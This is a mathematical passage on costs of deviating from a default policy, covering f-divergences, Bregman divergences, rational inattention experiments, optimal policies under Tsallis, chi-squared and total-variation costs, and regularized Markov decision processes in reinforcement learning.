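Suppose δ is continuous for positive probabilities and C(q, q) = 0. If there are at least three options and the cost obeys the data-processing inequality, then the cost must be an f-divergence. *α-Divergence Is Unique, Belonging to Both f-Divergence and Bregman Divergence Classes* (Amari, 2009) gives a short proof that uses merging.

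We can take δ(0, 0) to be zero, because subtracting δ(0, 0)(1 − n q(x)) from each of the n terms leaves the total unchanged. Let two options have default probabilities u and v, and let the agent multiply both by the same factor t. The two options are then like the two colors of bus, so merging them leaves the cost unchanged:

δ(tu, u) + δ(tv, v) = δ( t(u + v), u + v ).

For a fixed t, this means δ(tu, u) is additive in u. A continuous additive function of u is proportional to u, so δ(tu, u) = u f(t) for some number f(t). Setting u = q and t = p/q gives δ(p, q) = q f(p/q), and C(q, q) = 0 gives f(1) = 0.

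Next, let the agent multiply the first probability by s and the second by t. Merging must not raise the cost, so

u f(s) + v f(t) ≥ (u + v) f( (us + vt)/(u + v) ).

This inequality is the definition of a convex function, which completes the proof. Conversely, every f-divergence obeys the data-processing inequality, because we can carry out any random relabelling by splitting options in fixed proportions and then merging some of the pieces. Splitting leaves an f-divergence unchanged, and merging never raises it.

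The proof needs a third option to absorb the remaining probability. With only two options, u + v and t(u + v) both equal 1, so t is 1 and the first equation gives no information about deviations. Jiao and colleagues point out that neither Amari's proof nor an earlier one by Pardo and Vajda accounts for this exception. Their counterexample is 4(p − q)², where p and q are the probabilities of the first option. It obeys the data-processing inequality because it is the square of total variation, and it is separable because it equals 2(p − q)² plus the same expression for the second option, but it isn't an f-divergence.

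Any two-option cost that ignores the options' names, including every Rényi divergence, is separable, since we can assign half of the cost to each option. Separability therefore can't help narrow down the cost in an experiment with only two options. This exception disappears if the same δ has to work for larger menus. Extending the counterexample to three options gives twice the squared distance, which failed the bus test.

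Separability means that an option's contribution to the cost depends only on its probabilities under the agent's policy and the default. This is plausible if the agent evaluates options one by one, but less so if its search time depends on the largest ratio p/q. Without separability, Rényi divergences and every increasing function of an f-divergence satisfy the remaining conditions on menus of any size. Amari conjectured that nothing else does. Jiao and colleagues credit Polyanskiy and Verdú with observing that this is wrong, because a cost can also combine two f-divergences, for instance by taking the larger of relative entropy and its reverse.

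### Defaults that act like extra utility

Relative entropy becomes unique if we also require the cost to be a Bregman divergence. Take a convex function G of the policy, and let g_x(q) be its slope at q in the direction of option x. The Bregman divergence is the gap at p between G and its tangent at q:

C(p, q) = G(p) − G(q) − Σ g_x(q) ( p(x) − q(x) ).

Setting G(p) = Σ p(x) log p(x) gives relative entropy, and G(p) = Σ p(x)² gives squared distance.

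To see what this means for a decision-maker, subtract β times the cost from expected utility. Apart from terms that don't involve p, the objective is

Σ p(x) [ U(x) + β g_x(q) ] − β G(p).

The default affects behavior only through a bonus, β g_x(q), added to each option's utility, so changing the utilities could produce any change in behavior that changing the default does. For relative entropy, the bonus is, up to a constant, β log q(x), which is the implicit utility of the default in Ortega and Braun's derivation.

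As long as the best policy p keeps every option, it satisfies

g_x(p) = g_x(q) + U(x)/β + constant.

The utilities of successive tasks therefore add up. Suppose the agent in the running example, with q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and β = 1, receives the utilities (0, 1, 2) in two installments of (0, 0.5, 1), and its policy after the first becomes its default for the second. With relative entropy, it ends at (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), the same policy it would choose if it received both installments together. With chi-squared divergence, which isn't a Bregman divergence, it ends at (0.325, 0.334, 0.341) if it receives them separately and at (0.325, 0.345, 0.330) if it receives them together.

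If C is a Bregman divergence and t is the best policy, any other policy p falls short of t by exactly β C(p, t). For relative entropy, this is the identity we used to find the maximum of the free energy.

Squared distance has these properties too, but fails the bus test. Amari shows that relative entropy is the only f-divergence on probability distributions that is also a Bregman divergence. He also lists reversed relative entropy, but it has the Bregman form only if p and q are swapped, so it doesn't qualify as a cost measured from q. The uniqueness depends on the probabilities summing to one. For positive quantities with no fixed total, Amari finds a family of divergences that belong to both classes under a suitable choice of coordinates. They are closely related to the Tsallis relative entropies.

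Jiao and colleagues prove the uniqueness result for any number of options, including two. Their proof is easiest to follow when f is smooth. Let p and q be the probabilities of the first of two options, and let h(p) be the value of G. Equating the two forms of the cost and differentiating with respect to p gives

h′(p) − h′(q) = f′(p/q) − f′( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ).

Set p = xq and let q shrink toward zero. The last term tends to f′(1), so the change in h′ between q and xq tends to f′(x) − f′(1). Going from q to xq and then to xyq must give the same total change as going straight to xyq. If k(x) stands for f′(x) − f′(1), then

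k(xy) = k(x) + k(y).

This is the same equation that implied utility is the logarithm of a probability. Since f is convex, k never decreases, so k(x) = a log x with a ≥ 0. Integrating gives f(t) = a t log t plus a multiple of t − 1, and that multiple does not affect the cost.

Jiao and colleagues show that, with three or more options, a Bregman divergence that gives the same cost before and after duplication must be a multiple of relative entropy, even without assuming that it is separable. So someone who accepts the bus argument and also wants habits to act like utilities must use a multiple of relative entropy. The second requirement is harder to defend, because a habit might make large changes disproportionately hard in a way that no bonus to utility can reproduce.

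### Small deviations have only one price

The costs that survive the data-processing inequality differ less than their formulas suggest. Let f be smooth, and expand f(p/q) around p/q = 1. The first-order terms cancel because p and q both sum to one, which leaves

C(p, q) ≈ ½ f″(1) Σ ( p(x) − q(x) )² / q(x).

All smooth f-divergences are therefore proportional to chi-squared divergence near the default. The factor f″(1) is 1 for relative entropy in either direction and α for Tsallis relative entropy of order α. We can remove this difference by rescaling, or by adjusting β. The table gives the rescaled costs of the three policies that maximize the free energy in the running example:

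| Rescaled cost | Policy for β = 10 | Policy for β = 1 | Policy for β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | 0.0031 | 0.323 | 1.61 |
| Reversed relative entropy | 0.0031 | 0.327 | 11.39 |
| Tsallis, order 1/2 | 0.0031 | 0.318 | 2.19 |
| Tsallis, order 2 (chi-squared) | 0.0032 | 0.374 | 2.00 |

The costs nearly coincide for the first policy, which stays close to the default. For the last, which almost always picks the third option, the highest is about seven times the lowest. If deviation is expensive enough, every smooth f-divergence leads to roughly the same policy,

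p(x) ≈ q(x) [ 1 + ( U(x) − Ū ) / ( β f″(1) ) ],

where Ū is the default's expected utility. At β = 10 this gives (0.465, 0.309, 0.226) for relative entropy, against an exact answer of (0.465, 0.308, 0.227). An experiment with low stakes would have great difficulty telling these costs apart.

The agreement extends beyond f-divergences. The statistician N. N. Chentsov proved that, up to a constant factor, only one quadratic cost of small deviations never rises under random relabelling. This cost is Fisher information, which measures how easily data can distinguish two nearby distributions. Jakšić gives a proof of the theorem in his lecture notes.

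The proof relies on duplicates. Start with L equally likely options, and write v(x) for p(x) − q(x). Since names don't matter and the deviations sum to zero, the quadratic cost must be c_L Σ v(x)² for some constant c_L. Now split every option into m equal copies. The sum of squares falls by a factor of m, but the cost can't change, so c_Lm = m c_L. It follows that c_L = cL, with the same c for every L. Each default probability is 1/L, so the cost is

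c Σ v(x)² / q(x).

If the default probabilities are rational but unequal, we split each option into equally likely tickets, as in Hobson's proof, and get the same formula. The formula extends to irrational probabilities by continuity.

Chentsov's theorem assumes neither separability nor additivity. It covers the Rényi divergences, whose cost for small deviations is α/2 times chi-squared divergence. It requires menus of every size, so it does not cover the two-option cost 4(p − q)². It also does not cover total variation, whose generator f has a corner at 1 and therefore no quadratic approximation there.

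The theorem implies that raising an option's probability from 1% to 1.1% must take about 25 times as much effort as raising it from 50% to 50.1%. If effort were measured by total variation, both changes would take the same amount, 0.002.

### When the agent has to find out the facts

So far the agent has known its utilities. In the theory of rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims introduced, it has to learn about them. The state of the world ω has a known probability μ(ω), and the agent decides how much to find out before choosing an action a. The standard cost is proportional to the mutual information between the state and what the agent learns. If the agent learns only enough to pick its action, this equals

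Σ μ(ω) D( P(·|ω) ‖ P̄ ),

where P(·|ω) is the agent's policy in state ω and P̄ is its average policy over all states. Mutual information is therefore an average deviation cost, with the agent's own average choice as the default.

*Rationally Inattentive Behavior* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2019) gives an example with two equally likely states. The agent takes action a 40% of the time in the first state and 10% in the second, or 25% on average. The relative entropy from that average is 0.054 in the first state and 0.072 in the second, for a mean of 0.063. Against a fixed default of 50%, the mean would be 0.194. The difference, 0.131, is the relative entropy of the average policy from the fixed default. An agent that can choose its default does best by setting it to its average behavior.

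Caplin and colleagues look for a behavioral axiom that singles out this cost. They start from "posterior-separable" costs, which equal the expected change in a convex function of the agent's beliefs. If the function is the same for every prior, such a cost is an average Bregman divergence of the agent's later beliefs from its earlier ones. They add *invariance under compression*, which requires behavior to stay the same when we merge or split states that have the same payoffs for every action. If two kinds of weather make an umbrella equally useful, the agent should be equally likely to take one in both.

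Like Amari's theorem, theirs shows that a Bregman structure and an invariance together leave only the logarithmic cost. *Attention and Information Theoretic Data Engineering*, a summary of this research, describes Shannon's cost as the only one that is both invariant and "uniformly" posterior-separable. Without uniformity, the convex function may change with the prior, and the average chi-squared divergence of later beliefs from earlier ones is then also invariant.

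Caplin and colleagues argue that compression only superficially resembles the chain rule. An experimenter can test compression directly because it restricts choices, whereas the chain rule restricts a cost that nobody observes.

### Counting red balls

Dean and Neligh (2018) ran such tests in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*. They showed people a screen of red and blue balls and paid them according to the action they chose and the number of red balls. The participants knew in advance how likely each number was. They had no time limit, so anyone willing to count could always find the best action.

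Four experiments changed different parts of the task:

1. Adding an action sometimes made people more likely to choose one that was already available. Models with fixed attention and random utilities rule this out, but rational inattention allows it, because a new action can give people a reason to look more closely.
2. When the reward for a correct answer changed, 81% of participants showed no significant violation of the conditions for rational inattention with some cost. But they typically responded less to rewards than Shannon's cost predicts.
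3. When the prior probabilities changed, the evidence on Shannon's cost was mixed.
4. When many states had the same payoffs, compression failed. People were better at telling 60 red balls from 50 than 51 from 50, even when the distinction mattered equally for their pay.

The prediction that failed in the second experiment was that the log odds of a correct answer are proportional to the reward. Shannon's cost implies this when the two states are equally likely and a correct answer earns the same reward in either. Someone who is right 70% of the time should then be right 84% of the time when the reward doubles, and 97% when it doubles again.

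Replacing relative entropy with another symmetric divergence would not solve the problem in the fourth result. If 51 and 60 red balls are equally likely and have the same payoffs, any strictly convex cost that ignores the states' names predicts the same behavior in both cases. But numbers of balls, like the pianist's keys, have distances between them, so even the mildest invariance requirement, that the cost ignore the states' names, fails here.

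Invariance under compression therefore doesn't describe how people inspect a screen, but it could still be a good standard for an ideal agent. The argument for that standard is that if information about payoffs is equally hard to get however the world presents it, an agent gains nothing by responding to details that don't affect its payoffs. Choice frequencies can't refute this conditional claim, but they can show that its premise is false for human vision. The results also don't show that people reason badly. Telling 51 from 50 takes more careful counting, so someone who sensibly limits their counting effort will make more mistakes there.

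The evidence also bears only indirectly on the cost of leaving a habit, because Dean and Neligh varied the states that people had to recognize, not options with established default probabilities. A direct test of duplication would first train people to choose options with known frequencies, then split one option into two copies and check whether the copies' combined probability differed from the original option's.

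To fit their data, Dean and Neligh needed two changes to Shannon's cost, a conclusion they also reached in the published version (2023). The first change, an idea from Hébert and Woodford, groups the states into overlapping neighborhoods, so that the cost of telling two states apart depends on how many neighborhoods they share. The second allows a weaker response to rewards, either by replacing the entropy with a generalized form based on powers or by applying a nonlinear function to mutual information. In *Modeling information acquisition*, Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2025) have since proposed a broader class of costs, "f-information", built from divergences among several distributions at once. They derive the conditions for optimal choice under this class, which includes both Shannon's cost and the posterior-separable costs.

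## The optimal policy when the cost is another f-divergence

Dean and Neligh's participants responded less to rewards than a relative-entropy cost predicts. Other divergences lead to weaker or stronger responses, and under some of them the agent stops using its worst options altogether. To compare them we need the best policy for a general f-divergence, which maximizes

Σ p(x) U(x) − β Σ q(x) f( p(x)/q(x) ).

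Suppose f is strictly convex with derivative f′, and every default probability is positive. Adding a multiple of t − 1 to f doesn't change the divergence, so we can choose the version with f′(1) = 0. We can also rescale f so that f″(1) = 1. All the costs then agree to second order for small deviations, and any difference between policies at the same β comes from the shape of the cost. Relative entropy already has f″(1) = 1 in both directions. Chi-squared divergence has f″(1) = 2, so we halve it.

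### Solving for the policy

Let λ be the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. The constraint p(x) ≥ 0 gets a multiplier κ(x) ≥ 0, which can be positive only if p(x) is zero. At the optimum, the derivative with respect to each p(x) is zero:

U(x) − β f′( p(x)/q(x) ) − λ + κ(x) = 0.

For an option that the agent uses, κ(x) = 0 and f′(p(x)/q(x)) = (U(x) − λ)/β. If f′ has a finite limit f′(0) at zero, this equation has no solution when (U(x) − λ)/β is below that limit, and the agent gives the option probability zero. One formula covers both cases:

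p(x) = q(x) h( (U(x) − λ)/β ),

where h is the inverse of f′, cut off at zero when its argument is f′(0) or less.

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves the formula for divergences whose f′ is undefined at zero, so no option's probability falls to zero. This condition excludes chi-squared divergence and total variation. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) gives the version with the cut-off. Both papers are about training language models on human preferences, where q is the model before this training and U is the reward for a response.

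Raising λ lowers the probability of every option in use, so only one λ makes the probabilities sum to one. It lies between the lowest and highest utilities, because setting λ to the lowest would give every option at least its default probability, and setting it to the highest would give every option at most that. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (Labbi, Tiapkin et al., 2026) therefore finds λ by repeatedly halving an interval. The paper calls the resulting policy the "f-softargmax", a construction from *Loss Functions and Operators Generated by f-Divergences* (Roulet, Liu et al., 2025), which used it to build loss functions for classifiers.

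The multiplier λ is the agent's break-even utility. Since h(0) = 1, an option with utility λ keeps its default probability, while options with higher utility gain probability and options with lower utility lose it.

Here are the solutions for the main costs, with s short for (U(x) − λ)/β:

| Cost | p(x)/q(x) | When an option drops out | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | exp(s) | Never | β log Z |
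| Reversed relative entropy | 1/(1 − s) | Never | By root search |
| Halved chi-squared | 1 + s | U(x) ≤ λ − β | Default's expected utility, if no option drops out |
| Tsallis, order α > 1 | (1 + (α−1)s)^(1/(α−1)) | U(x) ≤ λ − β/(α−1) | Usually by root search |
| Tsallis, order α < 1 | (1 − (1−α)s)^(−1/(1−α)) | Never | Usually by root search |
| Total variation | 0, 1, or more than 1 for the best option | U(x) < U_max − 2β | U_max − β |

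### The value as a minimum

The value of the decision problem has a general formula too. Write r(x) for p(x)/q(x). Because the probabilities sum to one, the agent's objective equals

λ + Σ q(x) [ r(x) ( U(x) − λ ) − β f( r(x) ) ]

for any number λ. Let f*(s) be the largest value of st − f(t) over all t ≥ 0, a function known as the convex conjugate of f. Each bracket is at most β f*( (U(x) − λ)/β ), so no policy can achieve more than

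λ + β Σ q(x) f*( (U(x) − λ)/β ).

The policy in the previous subsection reaches this bound at its own λ, because h(s) is the t that maximizes st − f(t). The policy is therefore optimal, and its value is the minimum of the bound over λ. For relative entropy, f*(s) = exp(s) − 1, and the minimum is β log Z, as before. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) tabulates the conjugates of six common divergences.

The formula is a mirror image of the optimized certainty equivalent, which Ben-Tal and Teboulle (2007), in *An Old-New Concept of Convex Risk Measures*, link to f-divergences by the same duality. They had introduced it in 1986, in *Expected Utility, Penalty Functions, and Duality in Stochastic Nonlinear Programming*. For an uncertain payoff X and a concave utility function u, it is the maximum over η of

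η + E[ u(X − η) ],

in the form that Arai, Asano and Nishide (2017), in *Optimal Initial Capital Induced by the Optimized Certainty Equivalent*, also use. We can think of η as money that someone spends today against an uncertain income, leaving X − η for later.

Ben-Tal and Teboulle's optimized certainty equivalent describes a cautious person, who values X as if someone else could shift probability toward the bad payoffs, subject to a penalty. A deliberating agent shifts probability toward the good payoffs instead, so its value is the negative of the optimized certainty equivalent of the negated utilities, with u(y) = −β f*(−y/β). Relative entropy corresponds to an exponential u, and halved chi-squared to a quadratic u that becomes flat once it reaches its peak.

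An agent may have a fixed limit on its divergence from the default policy instead of a fixed weight β on that divergence. *Entropic Regularization of Markov Decision Processes* (Belousov and Peters, 2019) handles this case by adding β times the limit to the bound and minimizing over both β and λ. The policy keeps the same form, but β now depends on the utilities.

### The three-option example

In the running example, q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), U = (0, 1, 2) and β = 1. The table also shows what happens when the third option's utility rises to 4.

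| Cost | λ | Policy, U = (0, 1, 2) | Value | Policy, U = (0, 1, 4) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsallis, order 3 | 0.449 | (0.160, 0.435, 0.405) | 0.980 | (0.010, 0.424, 0.566) | 1.958 |
| Halved chi-squared | 0.700 | (0.150, 0.390, 0.460) | 1.005 | (0, 0.240, 0.760) | 2.240 |
| Relative entropy | 1.027 | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) | 1.027 | (0.041, 0.067, 0.892) | 2.504 |
| Tsallis, order 1/2 | 1.199 | (0.195, 0.248, 0.556) | 1.037 | (0.081, 0.076, 0.843) | 2.499 |
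| Reversed relative entropy | 1.353 | (0.212, 0.222, 0.566) | 1.043 | (0.118, 0.092, 0.790) | 2.450 |

The values in the first problem are close together, but the policies differ noticeably. The second option has a utility of 1, which is above the break-even point for halved chi-squared and just below the one for relative entropy. The agent therefore raises that option's probability from 0.3 to 0.39 under halved chi-squared and lowers it slightly under relative entropy.

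### Halved chi-squared: linear growth and a cut-off

Under halved chi-squared, the ratio p/q rises linearly with utility. If no option's probability falls to zero, the ratio is 1 + (U(x) − λ)/β. Its average over the default must be 1, so λ is the default's expected utility. With U = (0, 1, 2) and β = 1, λ is 0.7 and the three ratios are 0.3, 1.3 and 2.3.

With U = (0, 1, 4), the default's expected utility is 1.1, and the same formula would give the first option a probability of −0.05. The agent therefore gives it probability zero, which changes λ to m − β(1/Q − 1), where Q is the total default probability of the remaining options and m is their average utility under the default. Here Q = 0.5 and m = 2.2, so λ = 1.2, and the remaining options' probabilities are 0.8 and 3.8 times their default values. In a larger problem, the agent can repeatedly remove the option with the lowest utility and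 recalculate λ until no probability is negative.

Two of the consequences would be easy to observe. First, the agent stops choosing the first option once the third option's utility reaches 3.5, although nothing about the first option has changed. Second, the agent can be perfectly rational at a positive β. It always takes the best option if that option's utility exceeds every other option's by at least β/q*, where q* is the best option's default probability. In the original example this happens at β = 0.2. Under relative entropy, every option keeps some probability at any positive β.

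As long as no option drops out, the value is

E_q[U] + Var_q[U] / (2β),

the default's expected utility plus a multiple of its variance. In the example this is 0.7 + 0.61/2 = 1.005. Investors in the standard mean-variance theory of finance subtract a multiple of the variance, because they can't choose which outcome they get. The deliberating agent can lean toward the better options, so it gains from a wide spread. (With a fixed budget B for halved chi-squared, it would gain √(2B) times the standard deviation.)

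The variance formula is wrong when the optimal policy gives an option zero probability. With U = (0, 1, 4), it gives 2.245, slightly above the true value of 2.240. Raising the first option's utility from 0 to 0.1 lowers the formula's answer to 2.241, as if improving an option made the agent worse off. The true value doesn't change, because the agent never picks that option.

Mean and variance also do not distinguish a rare opportunity from a rare danger. Suppose the default picks one option with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. In problem A, the common option has utility 0 and the rare one has utility 1. In problem B, the common option has utility 0.2 and the rare one has utility −0.8. In both problems, utility has mean 0.1 and variance 0.09 under the default.

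| Cost, β = 1 | Value of A (rare opportunity) | Value of B (rare danger) |
|---|---|---|
| Halved chi-squared | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| Relative entropy | 0.159 | 0.135 |
| Reversed relative entropy | 0.184 | 0.129 |

For Tsallis costs on our scale, the next term in the value is (2 − α)/(6β²) times the third central moment of utility. This moment is positive for A and negative for B, so an agent with an order α below 2 prefers to face A, while an agent with an order above 2 prefers B when the stakes are small. We could, at least in principle, observe which problem an agent prefers, and this could help to identify its cost.

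### Reversed relative entropy: a ceiling above the best option

Reversed relative entropy measures how badly the new policy would predict the default policy's behavior, so it is natural if the agent has to keep imitating its default. It is less natural as a cost of deliberation, because it includes a penalty for choices that the agent no longer makes.

Write c for λ + β. The best policy is

p(x) = β q(x) / ( c − U(x) ),

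where c is above every utility. An option's probability grows very steeply as its utility approaches c. In the original example c is 2.353, and the third option, only 0.353 below it, gets 2.83 times its default probability. Multiplying the formula by c − U(x) and summing over the options gives c − E_p[U] = β. So λ is the expected utility of the chosen policy, whereas under halved chi-squared it was that of the default.

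Bad options lose probability more slowly than under relative entropy. When the third option's utility rises to 4, the first option keeps a probability of 0.118, compared with 0.041 under relative entropy. As β falls, the probability of not picking the best option shrinks roughly in proportion to β, while under relative entropy it shrinks exponentially. At β = 0.1 in the original problem, the agent picks the best option 94.6% of the time, compared with 99.99% under relative entropy. The steep growth near the top therefore doesn't mean the agent concentrates more on the best option overall.

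This slow decline fits the weak response to rewards in Dean and Neligh's data better. Take two options with equal default probabilities, and suppose the agent picks the better one 70% of the time. We can double the difference in utility and then double it again:

| Cost | Initial difference | Twice as large | Four times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved chi-squared | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Relative entropy | 70% | 84% | 97% |
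| Reversed relative entropy | 70% | 80% | 89% |

The resemblance is only suggestive, because no cost that ignores how similar the states look can explain all of their results.

Reversing relative entropy also changes what happens to options that the default never picks. Under relative entropy, giving such an option any probability has infinite cost. Under the reversed version, the option adds nothing to D(q‖p) directly, and the divergence rises only because the other options lose probability. Suppose we add a fourth option to the example, with default probability zero and utility 3. The agent raises c to 3 and chooses by the policy (0.167, 0.150, 0.200, 0.483), so the new option becomes the most likely choice even though the default never picks it. If its utility were below 2.353, the agent would never choose it.

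### The Tsallis family

These three costs belong to a single family. On our scale, its members have

f(t) = ( t^α − αt + α − 1 ) / ( α(α − 1) ),

which is Tsallis relative entropy divided by α. Order 2 is halved chi-squared, order 1 is relative entropy (as a limit), and order 0 is reversed relative entropy (also as a limit). The derivative is (t^(α−1) − 1)/(α − 1), and inverting it gives the two power laws in the table of solutions.

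Orders above 1 give a truncated power law. The slope of f at zero is −1/(α−1), which is finite, so the policy gives an option zero probability if its utility is far enough below λ. Researchers call such a policy sparse. Above the cut-off, the ratio p/q grows as a power of utility with exponent 1/(α−1), so it grows quadratically at order 1.5, linearly at order 2, and as a square root at order 3. High orders penalize large ratios heavily. In the original example, the agent with order 3 picks the second option more often than the third, because the third starts from a lower default probability and the penalty keeps the agent from raising it far enough.

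A higher order can make the policy less sparse. When the third option's utility is 4, the first option has zero probability at order 2 but a probability of 0.010 at order 3. The cut-off is closer to λ at order 3, but λ is so much lower that the cut-off is lower too. At order 3, the first option's probability reaches zero only when the third option's utility rises to 4.14.

For orders below 1, the slope of f at zero is infinite, so every option keeps some probability. The ratio p/q is proportional to (c − U(x))^(−1/(1−α)), where c = λ + β/(1−α) and every utility must be below c. The ratio is very sensitive to utility just below c, but far below c it falls only as a power of the distance, so poor options keep more probability than under an exponential tilt. Relative entropy, which is order 1, is the boundary between these policies and those for orders above 1.

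Belousov and Peters illustrate the extremes with an agent that chooses among ten options, starting from a uniform policy and improving it step by step. With a very large order, the agent eliminates bad options one at a time and keeps the rest about equally likely. With a very negative order, it gives most of the probability to the best option and spreads the remainder evenly, a rule known as ε-greedy exploration.

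A sparse policy can represent a diner who never considers some dishes, whereas a tilt gives every dish some chance of being ordered. In data, though, a probability of one in a million looks the same as zero. Sparse policies also reveal less about preferences. Once the agent always picks the same option, small changes in utility don't affect its behavior, so an observer can learn only that the option's utility exceeds the others' by enough to rule them out.

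### Total variation: all or nothing

Total variation, Σ |p(x) − q(x)|, has a corner at the default and straight lines on either side, so the general formula needs help at two points. It's easier to reason directly. Moving probability δ from one option to another changes two terms by δ, so it costs 2βδ. If the second option is better by more than 2β, the agent should move all the probability there, and otherwise none. The best policy therefore leaves every option within 2β of the best alone, empties all the others, and gives their probability to the best option. Its value is

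Σ q(x) max( U(x), U_max − 2β ).

In the original example, the first option's utility is 2 below the third's, so the optimal policy changes at β = 1. The agent keeps its default if β is slightly above 1 and switches to (0, 0.3, 0.7) if β is slightly below 1. At β = 1, these two policies and every mixture of them are equally good. When the third option's utility is 4, both other options are more than 2 below it, so the agent always picks the third, for a value of 2.4.

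Such an agent behaves as if every unit of probability it moves has the same cost, whichever options are involved. It ignores small improvements, and deliberation adds nothing to its value until some option is more than 2β below the best. Under a smooth f-divergence, an agent always makes at least a small adjustment, because the first step away from the default has almost no cost.

### Mixing the costs

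The slope of f near t = 0 determines whether the optimal policy gives some options zero probability, and its slope at large t determines how fast good options gain probability. Under a mixed cost, the policy can therefore treat poor options as it would under one divergence and good options as it would under another.

For example, Wu and colleagues list a cost with f(t) = t log t + (t − 1)², the sum of relative entropy and chi-squared divergence. Its slope is log t + 2t − 1. The logarithm dominates for small t, so the probabilities of poor options shrink exponentially but never reach zero. The linear term dominates for large t, so the probabilities of good options grow roughly in proportion to their utility. With f divided by 3 to match the other costs, and a utility of 4 for the third option, the policy is (0.034, 0.161, 0.805), whereas halved chi-squared alone would give the first option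 zero probability.

For the Jensen–Shannon divergence, f(t) = t log t − (t + 1) log( (t + 1)/2 ), and the ratio is exp(s)/(2 − exp(s)). For poor options this is close to half of exp(s), so their probability falls exponentially, as it does under relative entropy. For good options the ratio grows without limit as s approaches log 2, so s has a ceiling, as it does under reversed relative entropy.

### Utility as evidence

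The exponential tilt has the form of Bayes' rule. If q(x) is the prior probability that x is the right option, and exp(U(x)/β) is proportional to the likelihood of some evidence when x is right, then p(x) is the posterior probability. U(x)/β is then a log-likelihood up to an additive constant, and utilities from separate considerations add just as log-likelihoods from independent observations do.

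No other smooth cost in this section allows that reading for every problem. The likelihood of an option should depend only on that option and the evidence, but h( (U(x) − λ)/β ) also depends on λ, and so on all the other options. We can see this in the odds of the second option against the first when only the third option improves:

| Cost | Third utility 2 | Third utility 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | 1.63 | 1.63 |
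| Halved chi-squared | 2.60 | First option drops out |
| Reversed relative entropy | 1.04 | 0.78 |

Evidence in favor of a third hypothesis shouldn't change the odds between the other two, and only the tilt keeps these odds fixed in every problem. Under reversed relative entropy, the order of the two options even flips. Under halved chi-squared, a finite shortfall in utility is also enough to reduce an option's probability to zero, whereas Bayes' rule gives a hypothesis zero probability only if the evidence is impossible under it.

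How much this matters depends on what U represents. If U represents evidence, the other costs produce mistakes in reasoning. But a diner choosing between fish and meat isn't estimating anything and has no obvious obligation to act like a Bayesian, so the tilt needs a different justification in that case.

### From one decision to a sequence

Two papers from 2019 brought the general treatment into reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to act from rewards. Both use a Markov decision process, in which the agent takes an action at each step, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action.

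An agent learns from data collected under its current policy, and those data become a poor guide if the new policy takes it to very different states. An earlier algorithm, relative entropy policy search, therefore penalized the relative entropy between new and old behavior. To address the same problem, Belousov and Peters replace relative entropy with a general f-divergence.

In their version, the agent chooses ρ(s, a), the long-run frequency with which it is in state s and takes action a. These frequencies must sum to one, and the agent must enter each state as often as it leaves it. The second requirement gives each state its own Lagrange multiplier, V(s). Define

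A(s, a) = R(s, a) + E[ V(s′) ] − V(s),

where R is the reward and s′ is the next state. If ρ₀ describes the old behavior, the best frequencies are

ρ(s, a) = ρ₀(s, a) h( ( A(s, a) − λ )/β ).

This is the one-decision formula with the advantage, A, in place of U. The advantage measures how much better an action is than what the agent can usually expect in that state. Belousov and Peters don't assume a value function V, because it arises as the set of multipliers.

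To find V and λ, the agent minimizes λ + β E₀[ f*( (A − λ)/β ) ], the same bound as before. The average E₀ is over the old behavior, so the agent can estimate it from data it already has. With halved chi-squared, λ is the average advantage, which doesn't depend on V, and the rest of the bound is the variance of A divided by 2β. Minimizing that variance is close to the least-squares fitting that many algorithms use to estimate values. Since every smooth f-divergence resembles chi-squared for small changes, Belousov and Peters argue that the choice of divergence hardly matters for algorithms that take small steps. They also argue that this makes the least-squares fitting justified under any of these divergences.

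Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, charge the agent in each state for the policy it uses there. Their cost Ω can be any strongly convex function of that policy, meaning that its curvature never falls below some positive number. They discount rewards by a factor γ per step. The value of each state then satisfies

V(s) = max over p of { Σ p(a) Q(s, a) − Ω(p) }, where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ V(s′) ].

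The proof that this equation has exactly one solution uses only two properties of the maximum. It never falls when some Q(s, a) rises, and adding a constant to every Q(s, a) adds the same constant to the maximum. Suppose two guesses at V differ by at most d in any state. The resulting Q values differ by at most γd, and by the two properties so do the maxima. Each recalculation therefore multiplies the bound on the difference by γ, so repeated recalculation converges to a single V. In each state, the best policy solves a one-off decision problem with Q as the utility.

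Geist and colleagues also show that if Ω always lies between 0 and some number K, the policy that is best with the cost earns at most K/(1 − γ) less reward than the policy that is best without it. With the running example's default in every state and γ = 0.9, the bound is 16.1β for relative entropy and 20β for halved chi-squared. Reversed relative entropy has no upper limit, so this result gives no bound for it.

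One of their examples is Ω(p) = ½( Σ p(a)² − 1 ), which is based on a Tsallis entropy and leads to a sparse policy known as sparsemax. With N actions and a uniform default, Ω equals half the chi-squared divergence multiplied by β = 1/N, plus a constant. The weight on deviation therefore falls as the number of actions grows, which is easy to miss when the default doesn't appear in the formula.

An earlier attempt at a unified account, *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017), used convex programming for agents that maximize average reward. Geist and colleagues describe *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* as complementary to it. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) adopts Geist and colleagues' framework, with a general strongly convex cost, for agents that can't observe the full state.

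An agent can measure the cost from its own previous policy so that the cost doesn't permanently distort the result. For this moving default, Geist and colleagues (2019) use a Bregman divergence, while Belousov and Peters (2019) use an f-divergence. Amari's theorem implies that relative entropy is the only cost that is both a Bregman divergence and an f-divergence.

A moving default also makes sparsity permanent. Under a Tsallis cost of order above 1, an option whose probability falls to zero has a default probability of zero in the next round, and giving it any probability again would have infinite cost. An agent that underestimates a good action once can lose it permanently, as Belousov and Peters saw in their experiments. This can't happen under relative entropy if the agent starts with a positive probability for every option.

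## Rényi costs and caps on the probability ratio

The formula for f-divergences doesn't cover the Rényi divergences, which take a logarithm after summing over the options. The same method still works and gives a Tsallis policy, but the coefficient on the deviation penalty now depends on the policy itself.

### The first-order condition

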